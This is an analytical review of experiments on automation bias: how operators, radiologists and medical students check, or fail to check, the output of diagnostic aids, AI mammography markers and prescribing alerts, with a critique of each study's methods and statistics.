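Students showed little sign of checking less as correct diagnoses accumulated. The share of necessary readings they opened did not change significantly from block to block. Among students who had not seen an early failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 after 20. The experiment gives no support to the idea that each correct diagnosis makes people more likely to accept a wrong one, though two hours may be too short for a habit of checking less to develop.

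Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly, returning to its initial level after about 20 correct diagnoses. Meanwhile, the same students kept checking almost everything.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and another, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, lists exposure to failures among the remedies that have had little success. The AutoCAMS experiments justify somewhat more hope. Experiencing a wrong diagnosis made people check diagnoses more completely than a warning alone did, and it probably reduced errors, though it did not eliminate them. In a real control room, the next failure might come a year after the training, and nobody has shown that the effect would last that long.

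### Three ways to accept a wrong diagnosis

The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The student then answered a questionnaire about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. Reichenbach and colleagues compared the answers with the click log, which let them sort the 11 errors by cause.

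Six of the 11 students had not opened all the necessary readings. Four others had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. The remaining student had opened all the readings and knew that they contradicted the aid, but he could give no clear reason for accepting its diagnosis.

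So the operators made commission errors by all three routes: incomplete checking, looking without seeing, and discounting. Manzey and colleagues compare looking without seeing to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite a simulator experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Similarly, some prescribers have made errors after opening the right drug reference.

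The students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow resemble the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there. These students answered the questions after making their decision, so their answers don't show whether they misread the flow meter or filled in the value afterwards.

Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened. The other students' memory failures look striking by comparison, partly because a reading that exposes a mistake is easier to remember than one that seems to confirm what a person already believes. Some of the students who rejected the diagnosis may have paid no more attention than the others until they noticed one odd value.

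The ratio of incomplete to complete checks varied considerably across the three experiments with figures for both. The student numbers for the first experiment come from rounded percentages.

| Experiment | Students given a wrong diagnosis | Accepted it | Accepted it after an incomplete check | Accepted it after opening everything necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | about 14 | about 3 |
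| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

About 19 of the 46 errors followed a complete check. The table leaves out everyone who checked completely and rejected the diagnosis, so it doesn't measure how well checking works. Manzey and colleagues note that in their group's earlier studies, only a minority of those who checked everything made the error.

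The overall error rate also varied, from 74% in the first experiment to 12.5% in the last. The students in the last experiment had practised on two separate days and passed a 45-minute skills test, and half had already seen the aid fail. These differences probably explain part of the gap. The causes of the earlier errors are less certain, because only the last experiment used the questionnaire. Some of the 14 or so students who made an error after a complete check in the first two experiments may have noticed the contradiction and discounted it.

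Making the readings easier to open would not have helped the three students who opened the nitrogen flow reading and still believed the flow was normal. They might have done better if they had had to type in the value before ordering the repair, but none of these experiments tested that.

### A standard without an unaided baseline

The verification score compares operators with a list of necessary steps that the researchers drew up by analysing the task, not with people who had no aid. Manzey and colleagues had an unaided group and compared its diagnoses, speed and workload with those of the aided groups, but they didn't compare how much information the groups looked at. Aided students identified faults considerably faster than unaided students, which suggests that they looked at less information, but they may also have spent less time thinking.

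The standard also treats every check as worth completing. Manzey and colleagues describe their list as a model of "eutactic", or optimal, sampling, but their score gives no credit for skipping two slow adjustments in order to record the carbon dioxide level on time. That might have been a sensible choice for a student whose aid had been right every time so far.

The high scores also depend on the students' preparation. The students had spent hours learning to recognize each fault, and the researchers had told them explicitly that they must check the aid. In the first of the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, an ordinary fault occurred about once every seven minutes, which left reasonable time for a few clicks. The researchers acknowledge that work habits develop over months or years, while their students had a few hours. A score of 93.5% is therefore better understood as what well-prepared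 people can do than as an estimate of what operators do in an ordinary week.

### Circuit boards inspected after a robot

Linda Onnasch, one of the Berlin researchers, later helped run an experiment that did compare how aided and unaided people gathered visual information. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students inspect 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The students saw each picture blurred except inside a small square they moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of the board they had uncovered.

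Some students worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot arm had already inspected the boards and that red marks on the pictures showed the defects it had found. The robot had only imitated an inspection. Every defect was marked in the first three blocks of 80 pictures, but five of the 24 defects in the last block had no mark.

Students in both groups uncovered about 90% of each board. They took equally long, starting at about 19 seconds per picture and speeding up to about 11. But students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while students who worked alone found 4.2 of them. Both groups said they had put a lot of effort into the search and felt responsible for the task.

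Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards as before but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They connect this to the AutoCAMS results and to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a team than alone. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people checked the quality of chemical products after a human partner who made almost no mistakes, and they checked less often as time went on. People working with the robot, however, had the same recorded amount of looking as the group that worked alone, but their results were worse.

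The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The statistical comparison of uncovered area left out the last block, where the robot missed defects, although the two groups had similar averages in that block. The difference in detection was significant at p = 0.029, but the reported test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.07 in a two-sided test. Cymek and colleagues had predicted the direction of the difference, which reasonably justifies a one-sided test, but the finding needs to be repeated with more people.

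Students could also uncover part of a picture without looking directly at all of it, because the sharp square was a fifth as wide as the picture. The red marks may have drawn their eyes to defects that the robot had already found, and away from the rest of the square. In that case, some students would have missed the unmarked defects because they never looked directly at them. An eye tracker could help to distinguish these misses from cases where students looked directly at a defect without noticing it, but Cymek and colleagues chose not to use one because they wanted the students to feel less observed.

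## Readers of medical images that a computer has marked

A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, looks for signs of cancer such as a faint mass or a cluster of tiny calcium deposits. Software can mark places on the image that look suspicious. Regulators approved the first such product in 1998, according to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*. The older systems are usually called computer-aided detection, or CAD. Newer ones use AI, and many show a score for how suspicious each place is.

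Examining a marked spot helps a radiologist avoid commission errors, such as calling a healthy woman back for more tests because of a false mark. The software also leaves some cancers unmarked, so the radiologist needs to search the rest of the image to help avoid omission errors. Researchers need an eye tracker to find out how much of the image the radiologist looked at.

### From eye positions to coverage

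RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a typical eye tracker, used in a Dutch experiment on mammography. Two infrared lights in front of the screen illuminated the radiologist's eyes, and a camera between the lights recorded the reflections. Software used the reflections to calculate where on the screen the radiologist was looking.

Researchers next sort the gaze positions into fixations. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within 1.5 degrees of its starting point for at least a tenth of a second. A thumb held at arm's length is about two degrees wide. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends inside a chosen region, such as the area around a tumour. To measure coverage, researchers draw a circle around each fixation and count everything inside it as covered.

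The result depends on the size of the circle, which represents the area in which a person can notice something without moving their eyes. People see fine detail only within a degree or so of the point they are looking at, but they can notice larger or brighter things further out. Mammography researchers usually choose a radius of 2.5 degrees. Du-Crow's participants sat 73 centimetres from a picture about 22 centimetres wide, so a circle of that size covered about 7% of the picture. A circle with a radius of one degree would have covered about 1%.

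The choice of radius can also determine whether two groups appear to differ. Suppose one person fixates on 20 evenly spaced points and another skips every fourth one. With narrow circles, the second person's coverage is a quarter lower, but if the circles are wide enough to overlap, they fill most of the gaps and the two people's coverage looks almost the same. No single radius is right for every target, because a large mass is visible further from the point of fixation than a speck of calcium.

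Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used a margin of about 1.1 degrees, but they counted every part of the lungs along the path of the gaze, including places the eyes swept past without stopping. People take in very little during these sweeps, so this method probably overstates what readers saw. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only within a study.

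### Searches by people without medical training

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) ran two of the best-known experiments on marks and eye movements, in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* Their 47 participants, who had no training in reading medical images, searched a cloudy grey background for a target among similar shapes. When marks were in use, they appeared on 75% of the targets and 10% of the other shapes.

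In the first experiment, the marks mainly showed people where a target might be. Participants found 81% of the targets when no marks were shown, but when marks were shown, they found only 56% of the unmarked targets. If all targets were equally hard to see, people would have to find about 89% of the marked ones to match the 81% they found without marks. Drew and colleagues found that the marks did improve overall performance.

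People with marks took as long over each image as people without them. With a narrow circle, their coverage was 40.5%, compared with 42.4% for people without marks, and with a wide circle there was no difference. This drop is too small to explain the extra misses by itself. If the unmarked targets were spread at random, people who skipped another 2% of the image should have missed about another 2% of them, but they missed another 25%. They must have looked less at the places where unmarked targets were, or looked there without recognizing the targets.

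The second experiment suggests that coverage is an even poorer guide to errors. Here the marks mainly helped people judge whether a shape they had found was a target. Coverage fell further than in the first experiment, but people did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets. They may have spotted the shapes easily and needed their time to tell which were targets. If so, scanning less of the background would have done little harm.

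One remedy is to show the marks only after people have searched the image themselves. The small study behind AuntMinnie's article suggests that hiding marks at first could improve performance. But people who know that marks are coming may search less carefully from the start. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues tested this with 52 non-radiologists in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (2019). The participants searched artificial images for clusters of calcium specks, in one condition without marks and in the other with marks that appeared after a first search. Eye tracking worked for 48 of them.

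Participants covered significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks were coming, which shows that an aid can change how people look before it displays anything. The comparison is between the first of two searches and a single search, so it doesn't show that people looked at less in total. A study that used the first search as its unaided baseline would underestimate how much people look when they work alone and overestimate the benefit of the marks.

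Participants found many more of the marked targets than they did without marks. They did not miss significantly more of the unmarked ones, but this is weak evidence that the shorter first search was harmless. Du-Crow and colleagues left only four of the 40 targets in each set unmarked in their 2020 experiments, which reused the images and set-up. A moderate increase in misses would be hard to detect with so few unmarked targets per person.

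In the first of the 2020 experiments, a mark appeared only if the participant clicked on a suspicious place that the software had marked. Coverage was almost the same with the marks available (66.0%) as without them (65.1%). Participants found no more targets with the marks than without, probably because they had to notice a place before they could ask about it. When a false mark appeared, they accepted it about 70% of the time. In the earlier experiment, where false marks appeared without a click, participants accepted only 14% of them. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since people who click on a place already suspect it.

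The other 2020 experiment added a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the whole image was to contain a target. Participants spent over 10% more time on images with scores above 5 and over 5% less on those with scores below 4. Despite the extra time, they did not find a significantly larger share of the targets in images with scores above 7, and their false alarms on those images rose by more than a third.

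### Marks that attract attention without saving time

In CT colonography, radiologists watch a video of the inside of the bowel, made from a scan, to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Emma Helbren and colleagues tracked the eyes of 42 readers, 25 of them inexperienced, as they watched videos of 15 cases with and without a computer's marks. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), readers' eyes typically began to follow a polyp after 0.48 seconds with marks and 0.58 seconds without. Readers identified 87% of polyps with marks and 74% without.

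The marks also held the attention of inexperienced readers for longer. A reader can study a mark on a still image and then go back to the rest, but in a video, anything overlooked in the meantime may leave the screen. Helbren and colleagues thought that a marked polyp might cause readers to miss an unmarked one visible at the same time, but they could not test this because each of their cases contained only one polyp.

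In one study, radiologists looked at chest X-rays for longer, and at more of the lungs, when suspicious places were marked. Matsumoto and colleagues asked three radiologists to look for lumps in the lungs on 180 images, once with boxes drawn around suspicious places and once without. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, so that they were right on 80% of the images with a lump and 80% of those without. On the 96 images where a box correctly marked a lump, the radiologists looked at the lump 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer with boxes than without. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

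Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lump fast and then verifying thoroughly. But all three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. By the second session they had already read 180 images in the experiment, and practice could have made them faster and less thorough. The order of the sessions may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of the boxes.

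The researchers compared gaze only on images with correct boxes, but their accuracy figures also reveal what happened to the 24 lumps that had no box. Subtracting the correctly boxed lumps from the total each radiologist found gives these numbers:

| Radiologist's experience | Unboxed lumps found with boxes in use | Same lumps found without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
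| 5 years | 2 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| 1 year | 13 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The radiologist with five years' experience almost stopped finding lumps that had no box, and reported a lump on ten of the 12 normal images when they had a false box, compared with five when they had none. Yet on the correctly boxed images, this radiologist's median coverage was higher with boxes (53%) than without (47%), as it was for the other two. How much a person looks around when the aid is right may be a poor guide to what they will do when it is wrong.

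### Mammograms read with and without AI

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dutch experiment, the largest of these with practising radiologists. Twelve breast screening radiologists each read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an approved AI system. The system gave the whole examination a risk category, and the radiologists could also switch on marks that showed suspicious regions, each with a score from 1 to 100.

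| Average | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Cancers recognized | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Healthy women cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |
| Breast area covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time until first fixation on the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |

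The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well radiologists' ratings separate women with cancer from women without it. It is the probability that the radiologist rated a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With AI, the radiologists got the order wrong in about 3% of such pairs, down from 7%.

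The improvement in AUC is clearer than the improvement in cancers recognized, partly because AUC uses the whole range of ratings and not just the decision to recall. The radiologists missed cancers in 115 of 900 readings with AI and 165 of 900 without it. This reduction would be useful if it held up, but it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

Overall reading time hardly changed because the radiologists read examinations faster when the AI rated them low risk and more slowly when it rated them medium to high risk. With the AI, they also shifted their effort within each examination from most of the breast to the suspicious regions.

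Gommers and colleagues interpret this as a more efficient search. Two findings support that interpretation. Experienced radiologists cover less of an image than novices do and reach abnormalities sooner, so lower coverage can be a sign of skill. The radiologists in the study also tended to search more widely before they switched on the marks and to concentrate on the marked regions afterwards, so they had apparently looked for themselves first. However, Du-Crow's experiment suggests that even this first look may be shorter when people know that help is available.

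Radiologists who had come to depend on the marks could also have produced the same figures. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers behind the 2012 experiments, points out that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists working with it. He suggests that they could have trusted it more. But with an aid this accurate, radiologists who looked only where the AI marked would also have improved their AUC. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether they were still checking the rest of the breast well enough to catch the AI's mistakes.

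Researchers who study image reading divide missed cancers into three types: search errors, in which the eyes never reach the cancer; recognition errors, in which they rest on it too briefly; and decision errors, in which the reader examines it and dismisses it. If marks drew radiologists away from unmarked cancers, search errors should make up more of the misses. Gommers and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the three types, but they had a limited number of misses to compare and few cancers that the AI had failed to flag.

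Radiologists should find as many of those cancers as they do without AI if they skip only tissue that they would have dismissed anyway, but fewer if they depend on the marks. Gommers considers the risk fairly low, because AI reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. According to RSNA, she still recommends that radiologists learn to interpret AI output critically and feel accountable for their own decisions. The experiments with pilots suggest that a feeling of accountability may be hard to produce by instruction.

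### Cancers that the AI failed to mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Nottingham experiment that included enough AI mistakes to test these predictions. The researchers tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 examinations without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen the examinations so that the AI missed 14 cancers and put false marks on 14 normal mammograms.

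On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. This is strong evidence that radiologists using AI overlook some cancers they would otherwise have found. Memory cannot explain the drop, because remembering cases from the first round would have helped the readers in the second.

More surprisingly, readers correctly cleared more of the 14 normal mammograms with the AI's false marks (39%) than without AI (21%). If they had followed the marks, they would have cleared fewer. One possible explanation is that marks with low scores reassured readers about things that had worried them. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read her mammogram without AI. With AI, the screen showed three marks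 with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and just two readers recalled her.

Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. That would lower detection and raise the share of women they correctly cleared, which matches the results on both sets of mistakes. A group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown how much of the change came from repetition. Reluctance probably doesn't explain all of the drop in detection on missed cancers, which was the larger of the two changes.

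The eye movements changed much less than the decisions did. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers take this as a sign of reduced search effort, and they found no change in fixations when the AI was right. Less searching could still help explain the change in decisions if most of the lost fixations would have landed on the cancers. Otherwise, readers must have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them. The overall fixation rate does not distinguish between these possibilities, but dwell time on each missed cancer would help.

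On the normal mammograms with false marks, fixations were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56 seconds). (AuntMinnie reports this change for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false marks.) Shorter fixations don't necessarily mean carelessness. Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, recorded 20 readers and found that fixations were shortest on mammograms that were easy for both radiologists and AI, and longest on those difficult for both. A mammogram may also feel easier on a second reading.

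Experiments with untrained people support the idea that marks can affect both searching and deciding. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, asked people to look for masses in real mammograms. Correct marks reduced misses, and marks in the wrong place increased them. People were also more likely to misidentify a mass if it lay outside the mark. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that people more often mistook a cancer for a harmless mass when a mark appeared elsewhere. They made this error after finding the mass, so more searching would not have prevented it.

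### When cancer is rare

Two-thirds of the examinations in the Nottingham experiment showed cancer, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60. Cancer is rare in real screening, and Kunar and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.86% for the UK. They also describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for tools among overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and up to 30% when only one image in 100 did. A later eye-tracking experiment showed that most such misses happened because people stopped searching before their eyes reached the target.

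Radiologists may be less prone to missing targets because they are rare. One study added 50 mammograms with cancer to a screening service's normal work over six months, and readers missed more of them than in a test where cancer was common. But other studies of medical images have found that rarity has little or no effect.

Because cancer is rare, an unmarked image is also unlikely to contain one. Suppose that eight women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in ten. The AI would then miss one cancer in every 1,250 examinations. If a radiologist needed ten extra seconds per examination to search the unmarked tissue properly, and this always revealed the cancer, finding each missed cancer would take about three and a half hours. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend, but more than a thousand searches would find nothing for each one that succeeded, which makes the habit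 hard to keep up. The Nottingham readers had little previous experience with AI, so they had not had time to learn from such a long run of results.

How often AI misses cancers depends on which cancers one counts. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports on a system that rates each examination from 1 to 10. In Norwegian screening data, its newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Some interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram, so no reader could have found them. A score below 10 also doesn't mean that the software would leave the cancer unmarked.

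### The Swedish screening trial

Interval cancers are a good test of a screening programme because they include the cancers that everyone missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, two radiologists read the examinations that the AI gave its top score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

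According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

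Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures and the numbers of interval cancers imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from there being fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might not have caused symptoms within two years, so finding them would raise sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer.

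These results make it unlikely that dependence on AI does enough harm to outweigh its benefits in a programme like this one. The trial did not measure where radiologists looked. They may have searched unmarked tissue less and still found more cancers, because the AI's successes more than made up for what they overlooked, or they may have searched as carefully as before. The trial changed both the number of radiologists and the information they saw, so it cannot separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending difficult examinations to two readers.

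The most informative cancers would be those the AI scored low. Researchers could run the same software on the mammograms of women screened without AI, then compare how many low-scoring cancers radiologists found in each group. Most of these mammograms had two readers in one group and one in the other, so a fair comparison would use only the first reader's verdict.

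## Prescribers who can look up a medicine behind an automated alert

Prescribing software flags whatever looks dangerous in a list of medicines and leaves the rest unmarked, much as detection software does with a mammogram. Checking is easier to record in prescribing than in radiology because the software can log which pages of a drug reference a prescriber opened and for how long.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used such a log to study 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) had already reported the error rates from the same experiment.

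### One dangerous medicine on every list

The students prescribed for fictional patients. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient, for example because of a wrong dose or an interaction with another medicine. The students had to prescribe every medicine except those they believed contained an error. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

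Three of the nine scenarios interrupted students while they were reading about a drug, so the analysis of checking excluded them. In the other six, each student worked through a short list of three medicines and a long list of eight, each once without alerts, once with correct alerts, and once with incorrect alerts.

The students could easily open pages from a standard Australian drug handbook, and each alert linked to the page for the medicine it flagged. The experimenters told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the handbook and believe it if the two disagreed. The students knew when the alerts were off, and they had no time limit.

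An incorrect system made two mistakes in the same scenario. In an invented example, the medicine list for a patient allergic to penicillin contains penicillin, a painkiller and a blood pressure tablet. A correct system flags the penicillin. An incorrect one doesn't flag it and warns against the painkiller, which is safe. A student who trusts the incorrect system prescribes the penicillin, an omission error, and withholds the painkiller, a commission error.

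### Alerts as pointers to what to check

The first two rows of this table give the share of scenarios in which students opened each page. The last row gives the average share of task time they spent in the handbook.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page for the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Opened the page for the safe medicine with a false alert | – | – | 48.9% |
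| Task time spent in the handbook | 34% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

Students opened the page for a flagged medicine about as often when the alert was wrong as when it was right, which makes sense because they had to open the page to find out whether the alert was right. When the dangerous medicine had no alert but another medicine did, students opened the dangerous medicine's page only a third as often as they did with the alerts switched off.

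Students seem to have used the alerts to judge which medicine needed attention and, by implication, which ones didn't. This did no harm when the alerts were correct. Students spent far less of their time in the handbook than they did without alerts, but they were about as likely to open the relevant page. The drop in reading time alone therefore doesn't show that correct alerts made them careless.

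However, students who saw a correct alert were no more likely to open the page it pointed to than students without alerts. One likely reason is that the alert already described the problem, so many students may have seen no need to read about it again. Without alerts, some students probably opened the page because something in the patient's history made them suspicious.

The low figure of 15.4% may overstate the effect of a missing alert. Every incorrect scenario also contained a false alert, and every scenario contained exactly one real error. A student who had dealt with an alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they cannot fully separate the two kinds of error. A scenario with a real error and no alerts at all would have tested the effect of a missing alert by itself.

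### What time in the handbook measures

Unlike a count of opened pages, reading time distinguishes a glance from a careful read. But the students spent more of their time in the handbook when alerts were incorrect than when they were correct, even though they were much less likely to open the page for the dangerous medicine. They may have read for longer because the page for the flagged medicine did not contain the problem that the alert described. Total reading time makes this look like better checking, but they may have spent much of that time reading about the wrong medicine.

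The figures also leave out scenarios in which a student opened no pages, instead of counting them as zero. That left 466 of 720 scenarios, and software faults and other problems removed another 100, so the analysis covers about half of the total. If students with alerts were more likely to open nothing, the real drop in reading was larger than the table shows.

Measuring verification as a share of task time creates another difficulty. Students spent an average of 33.6% of their time in the handbook with short lists and 19.5% with long ones, which Lyell and colleagues interpret as less verification with long lists. But short lists took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds and long ones 5 minutes 25 seconds. Multiplying the shares by these times gives about 55 seconds of reading for a short list and 63 for a long one. The students apparently read for about as long in total, but spread that time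 over eight medicines instead of three. They were no less likely to open the page for the dangerous medicine when the list was long.

### Errors after looking and without looking

Students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of scenarios with correct alerts, compared with 47.1% without alerts and 77.1% with incorrect ones. If these rates held in practice, prescribers would miss fewer dangerous prescriptions with an alert system than without one, provided it flagged more than about 44% of them. This calculation ignores the harm from false alerts and assumes that people would rely on a poor system as much as on a good one.

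False alerts caused harm, because students who saw one for a safe medicine withheld it in 64.8% of scenarios. Without alerts, they left out the comparable medicine in about 8% of scenarios, according to the counts in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

The next table divides the errors according to whether the student had opened the page for the medicine in question.

| Error | Opened the page | Did not open it |
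|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, correct alerts | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, incorrect alerts | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine after a false alert | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The last two rows match by coincidence. The numbers of students behind them are different.)

Students who opened the right page made far fewer errors with incorrect alerts, but they still made errors in 45.9% of those scenarios. Some probably looked at the information without taking it in, like some of the operators in the spacecraft simulation. However, students who opened the right page also missed the danger in 35.4% of scenarios without alerts, so automation can't be the whole explanation. Matching drug information to a patient's history is difficult, and students may have failed at it. The difference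 between the two rates could easily be chance, because students opened the right page in only 37 scenarios with incorrect alerts.

Students missed the dangerous medicine 30 percentage points more often with incorrect alerts than with none. Opening fewer pages accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of that increase, based on two estimates. If students without alerts had opened the medicine's page in only 15.4% of scenarios, but had otherwise made errors at the rates in the table, they would have missed about 54% of the dangerous medicines, an increase of seven points. If students with incorrect alerts had opened the page as often as they did without alerts, their misses would have fallen by 12 points, from 77% to about 65%.

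The rest comes mainly from students who did not open the page. Without alerts, they avoided the dangerous medicine in 42.5% of scenarios, presumably because they often recognized the danger themselves. With incorrect alerts, they avoided it in only 17.2%. The absence of a warning may have made students think less about a medicine, or doubt a suspicion they already had. Or the group may have grown to include students who knew less about the medicine and would have looked it up without alerts.

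Students seem to have needed the handbook more to reject a false alert than to notice a missing one. They prescribed the safe medicine despite the alert in 80 scenarios, and had opened its handbook page in 60 of these. Many gave the handbook as their reason for overriding the alert. When no alert warned them about the dangerous medicine, they still avoided it in 55 scenarios, but had opened its page in only 20 of these. A false alert gives people a specific problem to look up, but when an alert is missing, as in the flight experiments, they have nothing in particular to check.

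### Lower mental effort among students who missed errors

In a separate analysis of the same experiment, published in 2018, the researchers tested whether busy prescribers rely on alerts because they have too much to think about. According to Lyell and colleagues' summary, students who made omission errors reported lower cognitive load, meaning less mental effort, than students who made no errors. There was no difference for commission errors.

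This counts against overload as the explanation in this experiment. It fits better with the idea that some students relied on the software to spot dangers and made less effort themselves. But noticing a possible error also creates work, since the student then has to look it up and decide what to do. Students who missed the error didn't have this extra work, so their lower effort may have resulted from missing it.

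Students did not make more errors with longer lists either, although they found them more demanding. Without alerts, they missed 45.8% of the dangerous medicines on short lists and 48.3% on long ones, so the two kinds of list may have been too similar in difficulty for the experiment to show an effect.

### Whether less looking caused the errors

Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely caused errors by making them harder to discover. The experiment gives strong evidence that the alerts changed what students looked at, because every student worked under every condition, in random order. The evidence that this change caused errors is weaker, because students chose which pages to open.

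A student who already suspects that a medicine is dangerous has a good reason to open its page, and would probably have avoided the medicine anyway. The link between opening the page and avoiding the error would then partly reflect the earlier suspicion. Careful students may also open more pages and make fewer mistakes. Students' habits did differ, since 34 opened at least one page in every scenario and 11 never opened any.

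If students who opened pages were simply better prescribers, they should also have made fewer errors when the alerts were correct, but the two groups' error rates were almost the same (7.5% and 9.0%). This modestly supports the causal claim but is not conclusive, because skill makes little difference when an alert already names the danger.

The evidence from reading time is weaker. Students who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their time in the handbook, compared with 28.4% for students who made none. On a typical short list, the difference is about six seconds. The p-value was 0.035, but the researchers had compared 13 versions of their statistical model, which makes a borderline result less convincing. The measure also combines all the pages a student read, and a student who found a danger may have kept reading to confirm it.

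An experiment could show whether seeing a medicine's handbook page helps students catch dangers. The software could open the page automatically for a random half of the medicines, including some with no alert. If students caught more dangers among those medicines, their earlier suspicion could not explain the difference.

Experienced prescribers might behave differently from students. Most of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and few had training in electronic prescribing. Doctors who know a drug well may not need the handbook. Lyell and colleagues also cite research showing that clinicians frequently override alerts, so practising doctors may be less likely to obey a false alert, but that would not help them notice when an alert is missing.

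Evidence from other tasks suggests that experienced people are less likely to be misled by wrong automated advice, though some still are. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

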